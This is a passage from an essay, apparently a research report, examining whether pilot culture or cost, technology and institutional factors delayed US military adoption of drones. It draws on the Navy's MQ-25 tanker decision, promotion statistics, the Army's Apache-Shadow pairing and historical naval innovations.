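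Affordability had been part of the formal requirement for three years by then. In a December 2012 memorandum, the Council had asked for an "affordable, adaptable platform". Brigadier General Joseph Guastella, an Air Force officer who helped run the Council's process, told the House Armed Services Committee that the requirement balanced affordability against performance. He said the Council's members had weighed the drone against satellites and all the services' surveillance and strike aircraft. Every service has a seat on the Council, so naval aviators could not have dictated the result alone.

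Mark Andress, the Navy surveillance official, told the hearing that the Navy was adding the drone's capabilities in stages mainly because of cost, schedule and technical risk. It is hard to judge whether the software was ready for strike missions. In 2005 GAO rated targeting and autonomous operation the most mature of the technologies the joint drone needed, and carrier operations among the least mature. The X-47B later dealt with much of the carrier problem. In the early 2000s Boeing's X-45A drones worked together to find and attack simulated missile sites, but a simulated attack does not show how a drone would behave with live weapons against an enemy who jams its radio link.

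Whether a drone is "ready" also depends on how much risk people will accept. Captain Edward McCabe, a naval aviator who taught air warfare, told Grant that people in the Navy shared a strong view that an armed drone must be foolproof and keep a person in control. A drone was unacceptable if anything could cut its link to that person. Grant points out that the services already use many weapons that nobody can call back after launch.

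### Grant's ten drone programs

Grant, an Air Force officer, compared five Air Force and five Navy programs to find out why the services had not adopted their most capable drones. He scored each aircraft high, medium or low on autonomy, flight performance, mission, technical sophistication and payload, then used his judgment to average the scores into an overall class. He counted a drone as rejected if the service abandoned the program. Adoption was weak if the service used the drone without changing its own core missions and identity, as the Air Force did with intercontinental missiles. It was strong if the service brought the drone into a core fighting branch and reorganized around it, as the Navy did with the aircraft carrier.

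He tested four explanations:

- **Need:** the service faces a threat that its existing forces cannot handle.
- **Institutions:** the service, Congress, the Defense Secretary and industry all support the drone at the same time.
- **Culture:** the drone suits the preferences of the service's dominant group.
- **Warrior identity:** the drone leaves people enough of the direct combat that gives them their sense of who they are.

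He followed each program through documents and interviews to see which of these were present when it advanced or stalled. The table gives the outcomes Grant describes.

| Drone | Service | Job | Class | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkStar | Air Force | Stealthy surveillance | High | Rejected |
| X-45 | Air Force | Strike | High | Rejected |
| X-47 | Navy | Strike and surveillance | High | Rejected |
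| UCLASS | Navy | Surveillance and strike | High | Rejected |
| Global Hawk | Air Force | High-altitude surveillance | Medium | Weakly adopted |
| Reaper | Air Force | Surveillance and attack | Medium | Strongly adopted |
| Fire Scout | Navy | Surveillance from ships | Medium | Slowly adopted |
| Triton | Navy | Surveillance at sea | Medium | Weakly adopted at first, more strongly after 2015 |
| Predator | Air Force | Surveillance and attack | Low | Weakly adopted, abandoned by 2015 |
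| Pioneer | Navy | Spotting for ships' guns | Low | Weakly adopted |

The services rejected the four most advanced drones and adopted the other six to some degree. Culture could explain this pattern, because most of the advanced drones competed with strike pilots, but so could cost and technology, because the same drones were the hardest to build. DarkStar helps separate these explanations because the Air Force dropped it even though it was unarmed and did not compete with strike pilots. Grant blames its unstable airframe, its overambitious software and the lack of a pressing threat.

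The Reaper, by contrast, carries weapons. Fighter pilots had long held most of the Air Force's senior posts, but the service embraced the Reaper because the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq had created an urgent need for it. This is evidence against the idea that pilots can veto armed drones, although the Reaper still has a pilot controlling it from the ground and flies mainly where nobody can shoot it down.

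Grant found no definite threat behind the Navy's decision to start the X-47 and UCLASS programs. DARPA had proposed the idea in 1999, modelled on its Air Force drone. Vice Admiral Ann Rondeau told him that the Navy never developed a clear vision of how such aircraft would fit into its operations. Another officer, Captain Markus Gudmundsson, said that aircraft purchases, crewed or not, seldom follow logically from a threat. If he is right, the Navy did not require its crewed jets to answer a definite threat, a standard that the drone failed. The lack of a threat also explains how the programs began better than how they ended. Grant writes that Chinese and Russian defences had made the threat more acute by 2014, but the Navy never built a drone to deal with it.

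He found stronger obstacles in the Navy's budget and internal politics. The Navy had built its aviation plans around the Super Hornet since the mid-1990s, with the F-35 to follow. In 1996 it planned to spend $81 billion on 1,000 Super Hornets, whereas it spent several billion on combat drones over 16 years. A carrier has little room for the spare parts, mechanics and storage that a new type of aircraft needs, so a drone had to be valuable enough to displace something already aboard. From about 2009 the Navy was also short of working strike fighters, because longer deployments were wearing out ships and aircraft, and federal budget fights made funding unpredictable.

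The dispute over the drone did not divide neatly between pilots and everyone else. According to Grant, the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the Navy's acquisition chief, and the aviation and intelligence branches of the Navy staff supported the cheaper surveillance drone. He lists Navy Secretary Ray Mabus and Admiral Jonathan Greenert, then head of the Navy, as supporters of the strike drone, along with Work, Forbes and Senator McCain.

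His interviews nonetheless contain the best direct evidence for a cultural cause. McCabe said naval aviators fought the X-47 and UCLASS until both went away. People who worked on J-UCAS, the joint program of the mid-2000s, commonly pronounced its name "jackass". Four of the five aviators whose views he compares stressed culture's influence. The exception was Captain Michael Wallace, who had commanded a carrier air wing. Wallace thought pilots found the technology exciting but saw no clear use for it, and he expected them to welcome a drone that took on the most dangerous targets. His pilots had been glad to receive video from Air Force drones in their cockpits over Iraq and Afghanistan.

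Grant concluded that every adoption involved a gap that the drone filled, mature technology and steady funding. When funding disappeared or fell sharply for more than a year, the requirements changed. Institutional forces such as budget priorities and personnel rules had the most influence overall, while culture affected how quickly and how fully a service adopted a drone. He warns that people overrate culture because it so often favors the same outcome as the other causes, and he thinks some apparent prejudice was practical resistance to badly planned aircraft.

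His conclusion is more careful than the single-cause accounts, but what he calls "need" depends partly on culture. He asks whether the services agreed that they had a problem, and aviators were among the officers who had to agree. He also found naval aviators more entrenched against drones than Air Force pilots, and thought the Navy's split between aviators and ship officers had partly hidden this. His evidence is limited because he relied on judgment to measure each factor's influence, could not use classified documents, and drew many of his Navy interviews from colleagues at his own school.

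### Applying the test

Testing whether culture is the cause means checking whether the machine works, whether it is needed, what it costs, who resists it, and how the organization treats similar machines that threaten nobody.

The X-47B worked as a carrier aircraft, but the Navy had chosen not to arm it, so nobody knew whether it would work as a strike aircraft. Leaving it unarmed was sensible for a demonstration of carrier flying, but it meant that in 2015 the strike drone's supporters had no strike trial to cite.

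Outside naval aviation, the Pentagon's 2006 strategy review, Forbes's subcommittee and several independent analysts had all called for a strike drone. But the need for a tanker was also real and on record before 2016, so it was not a pretext the Navy invented that year. Andress told the House Armed Services Committee that the Navy's planning scenarios for UCLASS included giving fuel to other aircraft. The design already required two mounts under the aircraft, each able to carry 3,000 pounds of fuel, weapons or sensors. Ronald O'Rourke, a naval specialist at the Congressional Research Service, said that more than one person from the Navy and industry had raised the carrier's refuelling burden with him.

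Whether the Navy could afford the strike drone is the least settled point. Congress was offering extra money, and the program had about $818 million across 2015 and 2016, compared with $89 million for the tanker's first year. But a year or two of development money does not pay for a fleet. Shawn Brimley, an analyst at a Washington think tank, assumed for the sake of argument that a more ambitious drone might cost 20 to 35 percent more, but said he had no specific estimate. Martinage said that stealth depended mainly on shape and added little to the price. Andress's figures suggested otherwise. Nobody at the House Armed Services Committee hearing had an independent price for the aircraft Congress wanted.

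The Navy does not seem to have treated every drone so strictly. It planned to buy more than 60 Tritons, a naval version of the Global Hawk, whose average price Grant puts at more than $123 million by 2015. At the same time, it held the carrier drone to a cap of about $75 million each. The comparison is rough, because the Triton adapted a proven design and flies from land, but it suggests that the cap reflected the Navy's priorities as well as its budget.

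The evidence on who resisted is mixed. McCabe's testimony and the aviation branch's support for the cheaper drone fit the cultural explanation. But Andress, who described himself as the sponsor of the drone's requirements, worked in the Navy's office for "information dominance", which handled surveillance, not fighters. The White House wanted a counterterrorism drone for its own reasons, and a civilian who had favoured combat drones made the final choice.

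The Navy did accept drones that would not replace strike pilots: the Fire Scout, the Triton and the tanker. A cultural explanation predicts this, but each of them was also easier to build than a stealthy strike aircraft. The QH-50, a small drone helicopter, is an older and equally ambiguous case. The Navy bought 786 of them in the 1960s to attack submarines from destroyers. Grant cites a historian who says the Navy ended the program by 1971, as concern grew that the drone would compete with a new crewed helicopter. By then the Navy had also lost about half of the ones it used during the Vietnam War.

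This evidence does not show that pilots' culture caused the choice of a tanker in 2016. Cost and speed explain Work's decision well enough. The case that culture played a role is stronger for the earlier decisions that left him with those options.

### Culture inside the requirement

Culture could have shaped the options without anyone in 2015 acting to protect pilots. If planners treat the crewed fighter as fixed, a drone gets the leftover money and deck space, and it can easily look unaffordable. Turner and Wickert trace this order of priorities to 2006, when the Pentagon committed hundreds of billions of dollars to the F-35. By 2015 the F-35C was much closer to ready than a stealthy drone, partly because of what the Pentagon had chosen to fund over the previous decade.

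The cost cap may have hidden a similar judgment. O'Rourke told the House Armed Services Committee that the Navy had based its definition of "affordable" partly on talks with companies about the drone it was already planning. This made the figure realistic but, he said, somewhat circular, because it nearly defined the affordable drone as the one with the current requirements. An official could then use the figure to shut down debate about those requirements.

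The drone's mission also determined much of its design. Martinage said the Navy mainly wanted it to watch the sea around the carrier and find targets for crewed fighters, which required 14 hours in the air. If he was right that this endurance ruled out a stealthy shape, whoever chose the mission had also largely decided whether the drone would be a strike aircraft.

Fighter pilots may not have been the ones who chose the tanker. A surveillance office sponsored the requirement, and one would expect such an office to ask for a surveillance aircraft. Wilson's idea of the core task applies to that office as well as to a fighter squadron. On this reading, several naval communities each preferred a drone that served their own work, and no community backed a long-range strike drone. Turner and Wickert likewise found no officers with enough influence to champion one inside the Navy.

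Internal papers could show how much of this happened, and several sets would matter most:

- The Navy's comparison of alternative designs from 2009 to 2013, with its cost estimates. A stealthy drone that looked too expensive before anyone cut the mission would support the explanation from cost. An estimate that changed after the mission did would support culture.
- The drafts and comments behind the Council's December 2012 decision, which would show who asked for less strike capability and why.
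- The Navy staff's budget papers from the same years. Grant cites a 2014 USNI News article whose headline said that the Navy had shifted the requirements to preserve its next-generation fighter. A memo weighing the drone against that fighter would be much better evidence than a headline.
- The estimates that officials gave Work in 2015 for the stealthy drone and the F-35C.

Much of this material is probably classified or internal to the Navy. Interviews can only partly replace it, because people who lost an argument tend to blame prejudice, while those who won tend to cite the budget.

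### Was the tanker a deliberate first step?

Work defends the tanker as a way to get drones onto carriers and let the Navy learn to use them. Even the critics thought this might work. Turner and Wickert wrote that the tanker might meet less resistance because it helped fighter pilots, and compared it to a camel getting its nose into the tent. Grant traces the MQ-25's technology directly to the X-47, and argues that both services have tended to adopt new machines late and then adapt quickly.

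The defence of the tanker is stronger for the ship than for the aircraft. Deck crews, control stations and flight procedures developed for a tanker can serve a later strike drone. The airframe is harder to reuse, if Martinage was right that nobody can add stealth later to an airframe of the wrong shape. The slow schedule also weakens the defence. Spataro and colleagues expected MQ-25 deliveries to take up to 12 years, which would leave little money for other roles, and the schedule has slipped since they wrote.

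A deliberate first step would normally come with a plan for the next one, but Work gave no date or budget for it. He expressed only a hope that the time and money would come. Spataro and colleagues thought that the Navy was moving toward another crewed fighter, while the Air Force was still considering designs that could fly with or without a pilot.

The defence does not rule out a cultural cause either. Turner and Wickert mention speculation that a tanker was the best deal the drone's supporters in the Pentagon could get before the Obama administration left office. If Work's side settled for a tanker partly because the Navy would accept one, the aviators' preferences influenced the decision even though Work did not share them. Work himself gives only money and speed as reasons.

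## How does professional identity turn into delay?

Pilots' attachment to flying can delay drones only by affecting decisions about whom a service promotes, what its staff officers ask industry to build, which missions drones get, who controls them, or what commanders tell their superiors about them. Researchers have evidence on each of these decisions, though some of it points to causes other than identity.

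### What pilots stand to lose

The Navy judges its pilots by how well they land, manoeuvre and fight from the cockpit. Those skills count for less when someone directs a drone from a console. In the Naval Postgraduate School thesis *Removed from the Cockpit*, Clark (2022) called the result a pilot identity crisis and asked how the Navy could keep it from slowing the move to uncrewed aircraft.

Clark used two ideas from psychology to study the Navy's change from sail to steam in the nineteenth century: people draw meaning from their roles, and they favour their own group over its rivals. On a sailing ship, the line officers, who held command, controlled the ship's movement by directing the men who worked the sails. With steam, that job passed to engineers below deck. Clark argued that line officers felt the loss of a skill that had defined them, came to see the engineers as a threat to their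 authority, and slowed the adoption of steam to protect it. Naval leaders made this worse by issuing orders that favoured sail.

She wants Navy leaders to build one identity for everyone who operates aircraft, drop the words "manned" and "unmanned", and give all operators a career worth having. In an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, she added a model of change by the consultant William Bridges, in which an organization must end an old identity before its people can take up a new one. She also advised leaders to stress how well drones fit pilots' existing values, which is hard to combine with ending the old identity.

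The steam case makes the mechanism plausible because the threatened group also had the authority to obstruct. But it can't establish how many aviators feel threatened today or whether they act on it.

### What aviators told researchers

In 2000, two Naval War College professors, Mahnken and FitzSimonds, surveyed about 1,900 officers studying at seven American military schools. *The Limits of Transformation* (2003) reports that their opinion on drones was unsettled. 58 percent thought crewed aircraft would matter as much in 2020 as they did in 2000, but 46 percent expected uncrewed combat aircraft to become the main means of strike within 20 years.

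In early 2006 the same two researchers surveyed nearly 400 officers with aviation specialties about drones and their own careers. All were attending mid-career or senior military schools, where the services send officers they expect to promote. Most did not fit the stereotype of the pilot who lives to fly. Only 35 percent said they would not have joined the military without the chance to fly. If they had to stop flying, 19 percent of the junior officers and 10 percent of the senior ones said they would leave before the end of a full career. More than 70 percent did not expect drones to hurt their chances of promotion.

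The services differed most over who should be at the controls. The table gives the percentage of each service's aviators who agreed.

| Statement | Army | Navy | Marine Corps | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only qualified pilots should control drones | 15 | 33 | 11 | 51 |
| Only officers should control drones | 10 | 49 | 9 | 55 |
| Drones are entering my specialty too fast | 10 | 5 | 2 | 15 |
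| Drones are not entering my specialty fast enough | 20 | 22 | 15 | 17 |

Mahnken and FitzSimonds concluded that aviators had no widespread or deep-seated opposition to drones. The historian Thomas Ehrhard, who studied American drones up to the late 1990s, had also found general enthusiasm in the Air Force and no obstruction by pilots. Senior officers in the 2006 survey were more open to drones than junior officers, contrary to the familiar picture of old commanders stifling young enthusiasts. Among senior officers, 26 percent thought drones were arriving too slowly, compared with 15 percent of junior officers.

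The researchers did find resistance to autonomy. About 59 percent of respondents said that only systems allowing direct human intervention should use lethal force, although little more than a third of Army aviators agreed. Professional identity may not explain this resistance, since an officer can object to a machine that kills on its own for legal or moral reasons. Fifty-six percent said they would rather fly a high-risk mission themselves than give it to a drone, which is closer to what Clark described, but that preference could also reflect doubt about the drone as well as pride.

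The reassuring answers are also limited as evidence because few of these aviators thought drones would replace them, so most had little reason to resist. Two-thirds expected drones to take over some of their aircraft's work during their careers, but only 24 percent of that group expected drones to outnumber crewed aircraft in their specialty. Mahnken and FitzSimonds warned that opposition might emerge once drones began to change careers and organizations, and that officers' later actions might not match their stated attitudes.

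### Who gets promoted

Most of the senior officers in the 2006 survey, and about half of the junior ones, preferred command and promotion to flying. The career prospects a service offers in drones can therefore attract good officers or drive them away.

From 2006 to 2012, Air Force promotion boards chose drone pilots at below the average rate for pilots of crewed aircraft in 20 of 24 rounds, according to GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2019). This may have been unintentional. The Air Force expanded its drone fleet after civilian leaders dismissed its top officials in 2008, as Grant recounts, and it needed crews quickly. Air Force officials later explained that commanders had generally filled the positions by transferring their less competitive pilots.

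Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Survey of RPA Manning* reports that Congress demanded the reasons for drone pilots' "persistently lower" rates of education and promotion. Air Force Secretary Michael Donley reminded promotion boards that drone pilots might have missed the usual career steps because the service needed them elsewhere. One drone pilot told Military Times (2013) that the basic obstacles remained, because it could take a pilot moving to drones almost a year to get a place in a new squadron.

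Drone pilots' lower promotion rates could mean that promotion boards undervalued drone work or that the pilots were weaker candidates. Air Force records give the second explanation some support, since the pilots whom commanders sent to drones tended to score lower on flight-safety evaluations. But GAO found in 2014 that the Air Force had studied promotions in general without analysing what affected drone pilots, and five years later the Air Force still had not done that analysis. Even if the pilots were weaker candidates, culture may have played a part, because commanders had chosen to send the people they could most easily spare.

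Promotion rates for drone pilots improved after the Air Force created a permanent career field for them in 2010. In 2014 the board for major promoted 29 of 31 eligible drone pilots, or 94 percent, the same rate as for fighter pilots. From 2013 to 2017, drone pilots' promotion rates were within ten percentage points of those of every other group of pilots in eight of the ten boards for major and lieutenant colonel. Air Force officials credited the new career field with producing stronger candidates.

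Promotion to colonel remained the exception. In 2016 the board promoted one of five eligible drone pilots and 32 of 51 fighter pilots. Fewer than ten drone pilots were eligible each year, so one or two more promotions would have changed their promotion rate substantially.

Higher command was even rarer for drone personnel. In *The Glass Ceiling for Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (Spinetta, 2013), an Air Force lieutenant colonel argued that pilots of crewed aircraft had controlled the service since its independence in 1947. In a passage quoted in Slashdot's *The Air Force's Love For Fighter Pilots Is Too Big To Fail*, he wrote that drone personnel held one wing command and fighter pilots held 26. A wing is a large unit, usually led by a colonel, and commanding one is a common step toward becoming a general.

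The Air Force needed almost three times as many fighter pilots as drone pilots in 2013, which accounts for some of that gap. But fighter pilots still had about nine times as many wing commands per required pilot. Time quoted Spinetta's three remedies: a separate drone category when boards choose commanders, a fairer division of wing commands, and an end to the rule that candidates must have flown crewed aircraft recently. That rule excludes drone specialists regardless of what board members think of drones.

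### The medal

In February 2013 Defense Secretary Leon Panetta announced the Distinguished Warfare Medal for people such as drone crews and cyber specialists who affected a battle from far away. It would have ranked above the Bronze Star, which troops can earn for bravery under fire, and the Purple Heart, which goes to the wounded. Veterans' groups and members of Congress objected to the ranking. Panetta's successor, Chuck Hagel, cancelled the medal in April and replaced it with a small device to attach to existing medals.

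There were signs of the quarrel in the 2006 survey. Only 15 percent of the aviators thought a drone operator might one day receive the Distinguished Flying Cross, an award for heroism or extraordinary achievement in flight. One aviator called the question "incredibly disturbing". Another suggested a new award for drone operators, which is roughly what Panetta later tried to create.

In *24/7*, a dissertation based on fourteen months of fieldwork among people involved in Air Force drone operations, Elish (2018) found that officers defended drone work as professional and selfless service, while it increasingly resembled a civilian job. The dissertation includes an image of a mock "Nintendo Medal". The medal dispute shows how little prestige the work had, and prestige affects who volunteers. In 2012 the Air Force could not find enough volunteers to fill its training places for drone pilots.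 In 2020, after promotions had improved, it still had too few pilots and sensor operators, according to GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020). Rapid growth also contributed to the shortage, as the number of drone pilots the service required rose by 76 percent from 2013 to 2018.

### Does a separate track protect the new work?

The Air Force's experience favours a separate career track for drone officers. Stephen Rosen's theory, in which new ways of war prevail when the officers who practise them can win promotion, would predict this. Mahnken and FitzSimonds thought a secure career path would draw officers into drones, but wondered whether separating them from other pilots would create a rivalry that held drones back. Crewed-aircraft pilots had flown the Air Force's Predator drones for a few years at a time and then returned to their old aircraft, which gave the dominant group a stake in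 the drone's success.

The Navy has gone further by training warrant officers to operate the MQ-25. Warrant officers are technical specialists who rank below commissioned officers. They can spend a career on one system instead of rotating through the staff and leadership jobs that a future admiral needs, which builds skill. For the same reason, they don't normally compete to command squadrons. If Rosen is right about how militaries adopt new ideas, the Navy's drone operators will have expertise but no route to the posts where officers decide what to buy.

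Clark also expects trouble between drone operators and naval aviation's two existing groups, pilots and the naval flight officers who work an aircraft's sensors and weapons. In the 1960s the Navy barred flight officers from commanding squadrons because they did not control the aircraft, and tension between the two groups outlasted the rule. She fears both will treat drone operators as outsiders.

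Having no specialists at all has also failed. Clark writes that pilots wanted nothing to do with the QH-50, the Navy's drone helicopter of the 1960s. Ship officers ran it instead as a side duty, often with little training and for only a few months at a time. This may help explain why the Navy lost so many of these helicopters. Low status can therefore lead to poor performance, which is then used to justify the low status.

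On this evidence, a separate career track protects new work up to the rank where the track stops. The Air Force's track leads to lieutenant colonel on equal terms, but by 2017 the numbers above that rank were too small to judge. The Navy's track will probably protect operators' skills but leave decisions about drones to others.

### Who writes the requirement and who controls the machine

Careers affect requirements because officers in headquarters posts help decide what a service needs. In 2018 the Air Force had 83 staff posts reserved for drone pilots and 330 for fighter pilots, more than twice as many after allowing for the size of each group. Air Force officials said drone posts were few because the field was new. This imbalance may have harmed requirements for drones, but no specific case is known.

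Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who had worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous systems, gave a clearer example in *How to Lose the Robotics Revolution* (2014). He compared two drones that a layman could hardly tell apart, the Air Force's Predator and the Army's Gray Eagle. An Air Force officer in a flight suit flew the Predator with a joystick from a mock cockpit. An enlisted soldier directed the Gray Eagle from a console, and the aircraft took off and landed by itself.

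Each service then resisted the improvement that conflicted with its own idea of the job. One person can control several drones if the software does most of the flying. The Army adopted this approach and ordered a control station that let one operator handle two aircraft. Some Air Force officers thought of such aircraft as "out of control". The Air Force classed better technology for controlling several aircraft at once as an unfunded requirement, meaning it officially recognized the need but gave it no money. In 2010 Defense Secretary Robert Gates directed nearly $50 million to the work, but Scharre says the Air Force did not comply.

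The Air Force flew its drones from the United States, but the Army resisted doing so. Army operators went to the war zone with their aircraft, so for every operator abroad the Army needed about two more at home to take turns. An internal Army study in 2011 confirmed that remote operation was more efficient. Scharre suggested a compromise in which soldiers would keep deploying but would also fly extra missions from home between tours, but the Army did not adopt it. He attributes the difference between the services to what each one honours, which is going to war in the Army and flying in the Air Force.

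This comparison is stronger than most evidence for culture because the aircraft were so alike that it is hard to blame the technology. Other motives may also have played a part. Early trials of multi-aircraft control had frustrated operators with poor screens and too many tasks. The Army also feared that if it copied the Air Force's methods, it would lose its drones to the Air Force, which had recently cut its own fleet. The fear had some basis. In 2007 the Air Force sought to become the Pentagon's lead manager for drones. The deputy defense secretary turned it down, but its leaders still hoped to get the role later, according to *The Struggle Over UAVs* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

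Scharre also noticed that the services readily used drones for reconnaissance and bomb disposal but not for air combat, and that the Army prohibited using them to evacuate the wounded. To explain how able officers could overlook a useful machine, he turned to research on identity-protective cognition, the tendency to dismiss information that would put a person at odds with their own group. That research was on people in general, so he is applying it to officers by analogy.

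### The Apache and the Shadow

The US Army's attempt to pair Apache attack helicopters with Shadow drones involved most of these decisions at once. The main account of it, *Army Aviation's Wasted Decade* (Steckler, 2026), draws on interviews with other officers and on Jake Steckler's own service in one of the Army's new air cavalry squadrons, which he joined in 2016. He is arguing a case, but he also admits that his own unit contributed to the failure.

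The idea began in Iraq in 2006, when an aviation brigade paired an Apache battalion with a drone unit called Task Force ODIN to hunt roadside bombs and important enemy fighters. The brigade's commander, Colonel A.T. Ball, reported that mission success rose from 80 percent alone to as much as 95 percent together, counting a mission as successful if it killed the enemy without American casualties. That measure is narrow, the numbers are his recollection, and nobody assigned missions at random to the two methods. Even so, a fall in failures from one in five to as few as one in twenty would be large.

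Ball's unit chose whatever mix of armed and unarmed drones suited the mission, and used drones as radio relays for places ground towers could not reach. It used an earlier version of the Shadow, but only in a limited role.

Ball passed these lessons to Army leaders, but the stopgap the Army built from 2014 was different. It put Apache helicopters and Shadow drones under one command. The Shadow would find targets and mark them with a laser while the Apache fired from cover, and the Apache's crew could take control of the drone from the front seat. An officer in the first squadron to deploy said the Army wanted to give Shadow operators a "gun pilot mentality". Steckler objects that nobody proposed to change the gun pilots' mentality. Ball blamed "vested interests in maintaining the status quo".

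The Army may also have been trying to save money. The Shadow was already in service, its manufacturer had designed it to work with the Apache, and it cost less than the armed Gray Eagle. The Army had earlier spent nearly $7 billion on the Comanche, a scout helicopter that it cancelled. A defender of the pairing conceded in War on the Rocks that it was perhaps not ideal but called it "the best solution possible, given limited resources". The Army also flew armed Gray Eagles elsewhere, so its aviators did not reject armed drones as such. Price can explain why the Army chose the Shadow, but it explains less well why the Army planned for drones to do only one job after seeing them do many in Iraq.

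The Shadow then performed badly in that job. It took too long to launch for Apache crews who were ready to leave immediately, and it could not fly in winds that the helicopters routinely handled. The squadrons trained to hide and to fly from rough ground, but the Shadow sounded like a lawnmower and needed a solid runway. Badly placed antennas disrupted the link to the cockpit, and the Apache crews were already busy. Even enthusiastic pilots would have failed with it, because these problems came from the aircraft and the decision to use it this way.

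Status made the faults harder to overcome. Experienced warrant officers flew the Apaches, led by officers who had attended flight school. The drone crews were enlisted soldiers with less training, lower pay and the chores that go with low rank, and the Army did not require their platoon leaders to have operated a drone. The two groups trained at opposite ends of the country. The Army also investigated Shadow crashes almost as it would helicopter crashes, although nobody was aboard. Crews who feared an inquiry had little reason to test the drone's limits.

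Jim Lollar, a former Shadow operator, told Steckler that infantry units had regarded the drone as a "valued asset" and that aviation units had seen it as "just a liability". The infantry had used the Shadow for the surveillance it was built for, while the aviators were asking it to keep up with an attack helicopter, so the difference in opinion may reflect the drone's task more than the units' cultures.

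### What commanders reported

According to Steckler, the Shadow's limits were clear from the start, yet the program lasted until 2025. When field-grade officers (majors and colonels) questioned it, their superiors blamed poor leadership or lack of effort. Officers below them carried on and "feigned progress" because the Army rewarded persistence and good news. Steckler's squadron became the first to qualify Apache and Shadow crews together at the Army's highest level of aerial gunnery, in a training setting it had arranged around the drone's weaknesses. In 2021 the Army named the squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for this work.

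Each such report gave headquarters a reason to continue. The Army was still publishing papers praising the pairing in 2024, months after announcing the program's end. When units left their Shadows at home, the program continued because nobody had to treat their choice as a judgment on the plan.

Steckler sees in this a paradox of military culture. The Army resists a new method and prefers to attach new machines to the old one, yet once it has started a change, wise or not, it won't adjust course. Both habits make sense given what the people making each choice stood to lose. A plan that kept the helicopter at the centre threatened no senior aviator's standing, so leaders could champion it as modernization. Abandoning the plan would have meant admitting a mistake, and junior officers who called it a mistake risked poor evaluations.

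Pilots' identity explains the first habit better than the second. A system that promotes people for reporting success could prolong any failing project, even one that no profession cared about. The remedies therefore differ. Steckler recommends giving drone crews better rank, pay and training. This would address their low status but would not by itself make commanders report failure, so he also proposes evaluations that reward candour and channels for soldiers to criticize equipment without reprisal.

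The Army has since disbanded the air cavalry squadrons and retired the Shadow, but aviators still describe drones much as they did in 2014. In *3rd Combat Aviation Brigade Builds the Future of Drone-Enabled Army Aviation*, Laga (2025), an Army captain writing about her division's aviation brigade, presents drones as additions to helicopters, which she treats as still indispensable. Yet Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Angle of Attack* reports that the Army has halved the Apache formations in each division's aviation brigade and cut pilots' posts to match, while giving priority to drone swarms.

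## What do older military innovations show about resistance?

People who blame pilots for holding back drones often compare them with earlier officers who opposed a weapon that later proved its worth, as Randy Forbes did at the 2014 hearing. These cases show what resistance looks like and how it can end, but they are poor evidence of how often resisters are wrong.

### Continuous-aim gunfire

Morison (1950), a historian at MIT, told the best-known of these stories, about how the US Navy learned to aim its guns. Hitting a target from a rolling ship was hard. A gunner set the barrel for the estimated range, waited until the roll brought his sights onto the target, and fired slightly early to allow for his reaction time.

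In 1898 Percy Scott, a captain in the Royal Navy, noticed that one of his gunners was shooting better than the rest in rough weather. The man was unconsciously working the gear that raised and lowered the gun, partly cancelling the ship's roll. Scott changed the gearing so any gunner could do this easily. He also remounted the telescopic sight, which had recoiled into the gunner's eye, and had his crews practise daily on a small moving target. Within a year his ship was setting gunnery records.

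In 1899 five American ships each fired for five minutes at an old lightship 1,600 yards away and hit it twice, both times in the sails. Six years later, a single gunner hit a target 75 feet by 25 at the same range 15 times in one minute, and half of his shots struck a bull's eye 50 inches square. This comparison probably overstates the improvement from the new method, because it compares five ships with one gunner who may have been exceptional. But the old method had also done badly in battle. In the Spanish-American War, 121 of the Navy's 9,500 shots hit, or about 1.3 percent.

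William Sims, a junior American officer, learned continuous-aim firing from Scott in China in 1900 and got similar results on his own ship. Over two years he sent 13 long reports to Washington, where officials ignored the first ones. When Sims began sending copies to other officers, the chief of the Navy's ordnance bureau replied that American equipment was as good as British equipment, so the crews must be at fault. He added that continuous aim was impossible, because in a test five men could not move a gun fast enough to match a roll of five degrees in ten seconds.

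The bureau had run that test on dry land, where the men had to move the gun's whole weight. At sea, Scott's crews were already doing what the chief called impossible, helped by inertia, which tends to keep a heavy barrel in place while the ship rolls beneath it.

Officials then accused Sims of falsifying evidence. He wrote to President Theodore Roosevelt, an extraordinary step for a lieutenant. Roosevelt brought him home late in 1902 and made him Inspector of Target Practice, a post he held for six years. Continuous aim was standard practice in the Navy by 1905, according to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a radio series from the University of Houston.

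Morison thought that some officials honestly disbelieved the figures and that others were defending equipment they had designed. But he gave most weight to officers' sense that a new way of shooting would change their places in the navy, which he saw as a society built around its weapons. Gunnery officers did soon become some of the most powerful men aboard, and promotions followed. However, Morison inferred this motive, and he allowed that the officers may not have recognized it themselves. The ordnance bureau's pride in its own designs could explain its replies without this motive. Morison also thought Sims had made matters worse by attacking people so fiercely that they could not give way without looking weak or wrong.

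Even so, this is the clearest of the older cases. The method worked at sea, it needed only modest changes to existing guns, and the Navy's shooting was plainly poor. A strike drone for carriers, by contrast, would have cost billions of dollars to develop, and nobody had tried one in its intended role.

### From battleships to carriers

Aircraft first helped battleships by finding the enemy and reporting where shells fell. Henry Mustin, who ran the Navy's flight school at Pensacola from 1915 to 1917, wanted aircraft to attack ships and land targets as well. Admiral William Benson, however, said he could not "conceive of any use the fleet will ever have for aircraft". Hallgren, a naval officer training to be a pilot, quotes this remark in *Technological Identity and Autonomous Systems* (2019) and argues that sailors had built their identity around the battleship.

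Many doubters had practical reasons. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Incubate Innovation* attributes their views to worries that the aircraft of the day could neither survive nor do enough damage. In *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation*, the Navy officer Jan van Tol (1997) identified weak aircraft and weapons as the main barrier to using carriers as an independent strike force. In the 1920s, the available bombs could not sink a warship, and naval aircraft could not have carried any that could. Torpedoes could sink ships, but attacking with them was almost suicidal.

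In 1921, before these problems were solved, the Navy created the Bureau of Aeronautics, which controlled its own funds and could keep improving engines and landing gear without fighting over the budget every year. Rear Admiral William Moffett led the bureau until his death in 1933. He had won the Medal of Honor and commanded a battleship, and Naval History and Heritage Command says he had a certain stature when he took over naval aviation.

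In 1925 Congress required the commanders of aircraft carriers, seaplane tenders and naval air stations to be aviators, so a young officer could take up flying and still hope to reach senior rank. Stephen Rosen uses this case, among others, to support his argument about promotion paths in *Winning the Next War*.

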